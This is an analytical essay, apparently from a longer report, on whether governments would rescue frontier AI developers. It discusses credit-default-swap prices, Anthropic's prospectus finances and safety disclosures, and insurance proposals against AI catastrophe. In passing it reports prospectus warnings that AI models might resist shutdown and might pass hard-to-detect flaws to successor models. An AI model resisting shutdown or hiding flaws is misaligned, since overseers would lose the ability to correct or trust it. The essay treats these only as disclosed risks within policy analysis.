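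Schneier and Sanders propose public ownership on the assumption that the companies are "too valuable to let die". Yet they also describe the best models as nearly interchangeable, with free open and Chinese models only a few months behind. If so, users could switch to another model when a laboratory closed. Their stronger reason for public ownership is that they want AI under democratic control, which would apply equally to a profitable laboratory.

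### What the price of default insurance reveals

Because an expected rescue makes credit cheaper, prices can show something about what lenders expect. The most direct is the price of a credit default swap, which insures a lender against a borrower's default. Traders quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, per year. Roughly,

annual price = *λ* · (1 − *h*) · (1 − *R*)

where *λ* is the yearly rate at which the company gets into trouble, *h* is the chance that a rescue then repays its lenders in full, and *R* is the share of their money they would recover without one.

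On 25 November 2026, insuring $1 million of debt owed by CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips, cost about $131,400 a year (1,314 basis points), according to a German market report, *KI-Schulden* (2026). Reuters reported record prices for insuring the debt of CoreWeave, Oracle and Alphabet, and cited a calculation based on S&P Global's figures that CoreWeave had a 68% chance of defaulting within five years.

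The formula gives nearly the same result. If lenders recover 40%, a common assumption, and expect no rescue, *λ* is about 0.22 and the chance of default within five years is 67%. If they think a rescue is possible, the same price implies that the company is in worse condition.

| Chance of full rescue, *h* | Implied chance of trouble within five years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 25% | 77% |
| 50% | 89% |
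| 75% | 99% |

The price of insurance on CoreWeave's debt shows that lenders did not regard a rescue as certain, because the insurance would then have cost almost nothing. They could still have seen a one-in-four chance of rescue, or even a one-in-two chance if CoreWeave's prospects were poor enough. Its prospects were not good, since its interest cost for the third quarter was $846 million, about four times its operating income (Protos, 2026). The price also somewhat overstates the danger, because sellers of insurance charge extra for bearing risk. *KI-Schulden* warns that a few trades can move the price in such a thin market.

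Prices soon eased. By the start of December the insurance cost about 1,167 basis points, and on 3 December CoreWeave cut the cost of a $4.3 billion loan after lenders offered more than $10 billion, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*. Reports that Trump might buy into Nvidia, one of CoreWeave's backers, appeared in the same days, but so did a lot of other news that could have affected prices.

CoreWeave is not a frontier developer, and a government might let it fail while saving OpenAI. But CoreWeave has contracts worth about $22 billion with OpenAI, so lenders would worry less about CoreWeave if they were sure that the government would keep OpenAI paying its bills. The high price is therefore weak evidence that they were not sure of this either.

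Evidence about the developers themselves is thinner. OpenAI depends on outside money. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the company expected to spend $45 billion more than it took in that year. In late November, bettors on Polymarket put the chance of bankruptcy by 2027 at 9% each for OpenAI and Anthropic. These odds could be low because bettors thought the companies were sound or because they expected a rescue. Alphabet, which owns Google and is also a frontier developer, paid only about 94 basis points even at its record high, but it has large profits from other businesses and would look safe with no prospect of rescue.

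A better test would track prices through an event that changed the chance of rescue and little else, as Gropp and colleagues did when German savings banks lost their guarantee. One such event occurred in the first week of November 2025. If lenders took Friar seriously, borrowing costs for companies that depended on OpenAI should have fallen after her remark and risen again after Sacks's denial. Nobody appears to have published such a study, and because the two statements were only a day apart, the effect might be hard to separate from ordinary market movements.

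## What a government can see of an AI developer, and what the models predict

Credit prices are hard to interpret partly because outsiders know little about developers' finances. In autumn 2026 Anthropic published its accounts, which gave the first detailed view of a frontier developer that isn't part of a larger company. They revealed much less about whether Anthropic's models were safe.

A government may be unable to judge either a developer's solvency or its safety. These are separate problems, since a developer with plenty of cash may release dangerous models and a careful one may run out of money.

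### What Anthropic's prospectus revealed

In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that the notes became more valuable as the company did, and that accounting rules count the increase as a loss. A government that looked only at the net loss would have taken it as a sign of weakness, although most of it came from the company's rise in value.

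The operating results were much closer to break-even. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to computing power rented at short notice and a donation-matching programme, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

A rescuer would care more about whether Anthropic could pay its bills. On 30 September it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026) and owed $70.7 billion over the next 12 months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). In November it sold 956 million shares to the public at $83 each and another $26 billion of shares privately (WGCU, *Investors scramble for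 a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). The sales raised about $105 billion before fees, so Anthropic did not need rescue in the near term.

Later years are harder to judge. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing. About half falls before the end of 2030, and Anthropic must pay for some of the capacity even if it doesn't use it. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that the total, then slightly lower, left out another $150–175 billion in possible payments under contracts with no fixed price. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. In the third quarter, revenue was running at about $68 billion a year.

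Anthropic's solvency therefore depends on future demand. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. A government can add up the company's commitments, but it can't easily check that percentile. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's bonds were rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

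The prospectus also shows that a rescuer would struggle to replace the managers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and is held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders. An independent trust elects most of the directors. A government that bought nine-tenths of the ordinary shares would dilute the other owners but still couldn't outvote the founders. It would have to make its help conditional on changing these rules, and the founders could hold out for better terms.

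### What unlisted developers and private lenders leave unseen

OpenAI has put off its listing until at least 2027. One source told Reuters that the company's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and might reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, but OpenAI declined to comment (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). OpenAI has submitted a confidential draft prospectus (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026), so the US securities regulator may know more than lenders do. But even a draft can leave out a great deal. Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in its confidential drafts and its first public filing, and completed it only on 2 November.

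Outsiders can learn something about an unlisted developer from its suppliers. But *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that before Anthropic's filing, its largest computing deals appeared only as part of larger totals in Google's and Amazon's accounts. A smaller deal with SpaceX was easier to find because SpaceX's prospectus listed it at $1.25 billion a month.

Private credit is harder for a government to see. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which is also an AI developer, agreed a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers through the investment firm Apollo. Lenders in such deals usually don't have to publish the terms. To estimate *c*, the external cost of a developer's failure, a government needs to know who would lose money if the developer stopped paying, and that can depend on loans to its suppliers. Anthropic,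 for example, has agreed to pay up to $86 billion to rent chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Its accounts show the rent it owes them but not how well the two companies' lenders could bear a loss.

### What developers must disclose about safety

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in models they use internally. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Neither law requires developers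 to send this information to the US Treasury, which would probably organise any financial rescue.

The frameworks leave much to the developers' judgment. In November, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the definition of AI-driven acceleration in research in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Rijo reports that meeting the definition could trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic wrote the definition and makes the estimates used to decide whether it has been met. California forbids developers from making materially false statements about following their frameworks, but it doesn't require an outside audit.

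Securities law has incidentally made some information available. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports. Outsiders could not otherwise have seen this kind of costly precaution.

The long list of risks in the same document is less informative. Anthropic warned of models that might "resist shutdown", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of. A careful developer and a careless one would both include such a warning, so it does little to help a government tell them apart.

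Even a developer may not know how safe it is, so a government could learn everything the developer knows and still misjudge the danger. The models of hidden condition assume instead that the firm always knows its own type. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. It also warned that models helping to build their successors could pass on hard-to-detect flaws.

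Bills before Congress would let the government see more of what AI developers do. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Neither had become law by early December. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow development only if the whole industry did.

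Evaluators who could delay a release would resemble the Texas thrift supervisors, whose departure led thrifts to take more risks. If they could only watch, they might have little effect on a developer's precautions, or might weaken them if the government responded to bad reports with more help.

### Charity hazard after an accident

The precautions a developer can take against overspending differ from those it can take against its models harming other people. It can keep reserves or sign contracts it can cancel in case it overspends. To guard against harm to others, it can test its models, protect them from theft and delay a release. A rescue that keeps an overextended company open is also quite different from public help after an accident.

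Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, examined the second case in his 2025 article on insurance. He names two conditions that must hold before charity hazard can arise among frontier developers:

- The possible catastrophes must be large enough to bring an emergency response from the government.
- People must see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up after such a shock.

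Trout considers the first condition met for now, because nobody can rule out AI-assisted biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure. He thinks the second is increasingly likely to be met, since administrations of both American parties have treated AI as critical.

A developer can benefit from government help without being insolvent. If the government contained the damage or supported the victims, the developer would escape costs it had caused. The government might also offer cheap loans or contracts to help the industry recover. Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and found that such charity was quite limited. The companies responsible relied on public emergency services and money, even if they eventually paid the government back. A developer that expected to repay the full cost would have little reason to become careless, though it would still benefit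 from not having to maintain its own emergency service.

A public backlash would have the opposite effect. Trout points out that the more a developer expects an accident to bring strict regulation, the less it can expect a bailout. In an invented example, an accident would cost a developer 60 if the government did nothing, 30 if it helped the developer recover and 90 if it restricted the developer severely. A precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points is then worth 6 with no response, 3 with help and 9 with restrictions. If help and restrictions are equally likely, the precaution is worth 6 on average, the same as with no response. In this example, charity hazard weakens precaution only if the developer thinks help is more likely than restrictions.

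A government might both compensate victims and shut down the developer, whose owners would gain nothing from the compensation.

Fear of a backlash doesn't solve the problem either, because restrictions would also fall on developers that had done nothing wrong. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators realised that they were "hostages of each other". An AI developer's precautions would likewise protect its rivals from restrictions, so it would take too few, as in Baris's two-firm model.

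### Charging for the help in advance

Trout's account grew out of an earlier proposal, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024). It starts from the premise that a government cannot credibly promise to withhold help after a disaster, so it is already an unpaid insurer. Trout proposes that the government charge for this insurance. Every developer training a model above a certain size would have to join a public programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk.

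Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000, and careful training lowers its probability from 1% to 0.2%. If a developer's fee equalled the expected harm, careful training would cut it from 10 to 2, so the developer would train carefully even if doing so cost 5. It would not do so under a flat fee, because the fee would stay the same. Trout criticises the old American scheme for nuclear plants because its fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so operators could not lower them by running the plant more safely.

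Setting the fee requires information that the government lacks. Trout doubts that an agency could make up for this with its own estimates, and suggests surveying experts, including the developers. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would pay them more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so an expert who expects the others to answer honestly can expect to earn the most by doing the same.

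A developer would still want to understate the risk to lower its fee. Trout proposes either paying very large amounts for honest answers or ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. His sample survey question also asks only how likely a disaster is for a model of a given size, so fees based on the answers would encourage smaller training runs rather than safer ones, much like the nuclear fees. To reward care, the survey would have to ask about each developer's precautions, which most outside experts cannot see.

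By 2025 Trout no longer favoured making the government the direct insurer. He notes that governments struggle to charge according to risk, and that the American terrorism insurance programme charges essentially flat rates, and only after an attack. He now recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks through a specialised private insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. Its members would pay in advance and could vote on each other's safety standards.

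Others doubt that insurers can do this. In 2025 Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff drew lessons from cybersecurity about the limits of regulating AI through liability and insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a way to verify what their customers were doing. It proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on one for aviation. The database would help insurers estimate the risk of common incidents, but not of catastrophes that have never happened.

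Insurers may also lack the money to cover a catastrophe. Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most $20 billion, less than a sixth of the cash Anthropic held in September. Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026). A developer this rich could pay for a $20 billion accident itself, so the main benefit of private insurance would be that an insurer has a reason to inspect it.

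### Which premises hold

No study appears to have tested the models of rescue on AI developers, so the judgements in the table are inferences from the evidence above and from how the models work.

| Premise | Fit for overspending | Fit for harm to others | Predicted risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government would rather help than refuse | Weak for one developer, stronger for several | Strong for victims, uncertain for developers | Higher where it holds |
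| Visible weakness attracts more help | Fairly good, if the government helps at all | Poor after an accident | More overspending |
| Reserves reveal need | Poor | Poor | Little change |
| Refusing help reveals strength | Poor while there is no offer | Possible if refusal is costly | No change yet, lower if refusal becomes costly |
| Past spending makes further funding worthwhile | Good, especially for suppliers | Not directly relevant | More overspending |
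| A firm in trouble can gamble | Better for unlisted developers | Good | Higher |
| Help comes only when many fail | Good | Partial | More shared risk |
| The government must act before it knows whether a failure is isolated | Poor | Good, but it may restrict everyone | Little restraint on spending, unclear for safety |

If a government decided to keep a developer paying its bills, a developer that looked weaker would probably get more help. Every dollar the developer had saved would reduce that help by a dollar, so it would have little reason to save, like the saver whose relative would top up her spending. The strategic effect would be stronger for a listed developer such as Anthropic, whose shortfall a government could calculate, than for OpenAI. But an official who thinks, as David Sacks does, that a rival could easily replace one failed developer would not cover the shortfall.

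After an accident, visible carelessness is more likely to bring punishment. The victims' needs would depend on the harm they suffered, and the government would have no obvious reason to give the developer more because it had skipped its tests.

Reserves are also a poor signal of need. In Lagerlöf's model, the needy save because saving is worth more to them, but Anthropic could raise more than $100 billion because investors thought it was strong. A weak developer would find it harder to raise money.

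Nobody has formally offered the developers a rescue, so they have nothing to refuse. Sam Altman gave up no money by saying that the government should not save OpenAI if it had bet wrongly, and the head of a failing company could have said the same. Publishing accounts, as a stock market listing requires, is more informative because a weak company has more to lose from it. But OpenAI's delay in listing is not good evidence of weakness, since volatile markets led other companies to postpone their listings too.

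A developer's refusal of government protection could reveal something about its safety if refusing costs a careless developer more than a careful one. Suppose the government caps liability for an accident that would cause 500 in damage, but lets developers choose to remain fully liable. Ignoring the small amount owed under the cap, refusing it would cost a developer with a 1% chance of an accident 5 on average, and one with a 5% chance 25. If refusing also earned customers' trust worth 10, only the safer developer would refuse. This signal works only if developers know their own risk, and they may not.

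A developer's suppliers may rescue it before any government does. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares, and each has a contract to sell it more than $100 billion of computing power. Much like the lender in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, they might find it cheaper to keep Anthropic going than to lose the value of their shares and contracts. This would give Anthropic a soft budget constraint without any public money. But they also compete with Anthropic, so they might prefer to take its customers as it shrinks.

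Financial trouble can make an accident more likely. Suppose a developer owes 100 and has assets of 80. If it spends six months testing a new model, the company will fail and its owners will get nothing. If it releases the model at once, there is a 30% chance that its assets will rise to 150, which would leave the owners 50 after repaying the debt, or 15 on average. There is also a 5% chance of an accident that would cost other people 1,000, or 50 on average. The owners would still release the model. Trout cites studies of other industries in which firms with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries.

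Expecting a rescue encourages a developer to overspend. But once rescued, the developer might be more careful with its models, provided its owners kept enough of the company to have something to lose.

Models with several firms fit the industry's finances fairly well. If the government would let one developer fail but rescue them all in a general collapse, each gains from depending on the same lenders, suppliers and forecasts as its rivals. Nosal and Ordoñez's strategic restraint would probably not counteract this incentive, because a developer's bills fall due over many months and the government could pay them while it learned more. If the developer's customers had moved to a rival, the government would see this in the rival's next results, at least if the rival was listed.

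An accident would leave less time. Other developers use similar methods, and the government might not know at first whether their models had the same flaw. It might then restrict all of them, which would weaken the reward for being careful, as contagion does among banks. A credible promise to let uninvolved developers keep operating would restore that reward. The promise would resemble Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski's systemic insurance, but it would protect developers from the government's own response.

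### When no payment can undo the harm

All the models of rescue assume that money given in time can reduce the harm. That assumption is reasonable for unpaid bills and for accidents that emergency services can contain. It fails for a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity, because no later payment can undo the deaths.

In Baris's notation, the rescuer's payment, *b*, then has no effect on the probability of failure, *p*, so the best payment is zero whatever precautions the developer has taken. The insurance and strategic effects both disappear, and the developer takes as much care as it would if no rescue were possible.

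A developer may put far too little effort into preventing a catastrophe. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the developer's effort. Each unit of effort costs 1, and a catastrophe would cost the developer 100 and everyone else 9,900. The developer chooses an effort of 9, which leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe. The effort that minimises the total cost is 99, which leaves a 1% chance. The whole shortfall arises because the developer doesn't bear the harm to others, so even a fully credible promise never to rescue anyone would leave it unchanged.

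Financial markets would not correct this either. As thezvi observes, if Anthropic's AI killed everyone, the company's shares and bonds would perform identically. Lenders have no reason to charge more for that risk, because nobody would be left to collect the debt. Trout adds that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks. A government would never have to pay for such a disaster, so saving public money gives it no reason to prevent one.

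A financial rescue could still raise or lower the danger. Saving an insolvent developer might let it go on training a dangerous model, but letting it fail might scatter its safety staff or transfer its models to a less careful buyer. The economic models do not determine which effect would be larger, and no failure of a frontier developer has yet provided evidence.

Public money can also reduce irreversible harm if spent before an accident, for example on better security. But if the government gave most to the developers with the weakest safeguards, the strategic effect would return, because a developer could get more by leaving visible gaps in its safeguards. Trout's 2024 proposal largely avoids this problem. It would spend the fees on safety research that every developer could use, and the public contribution to each project would depend on how many developers had put in their own money.
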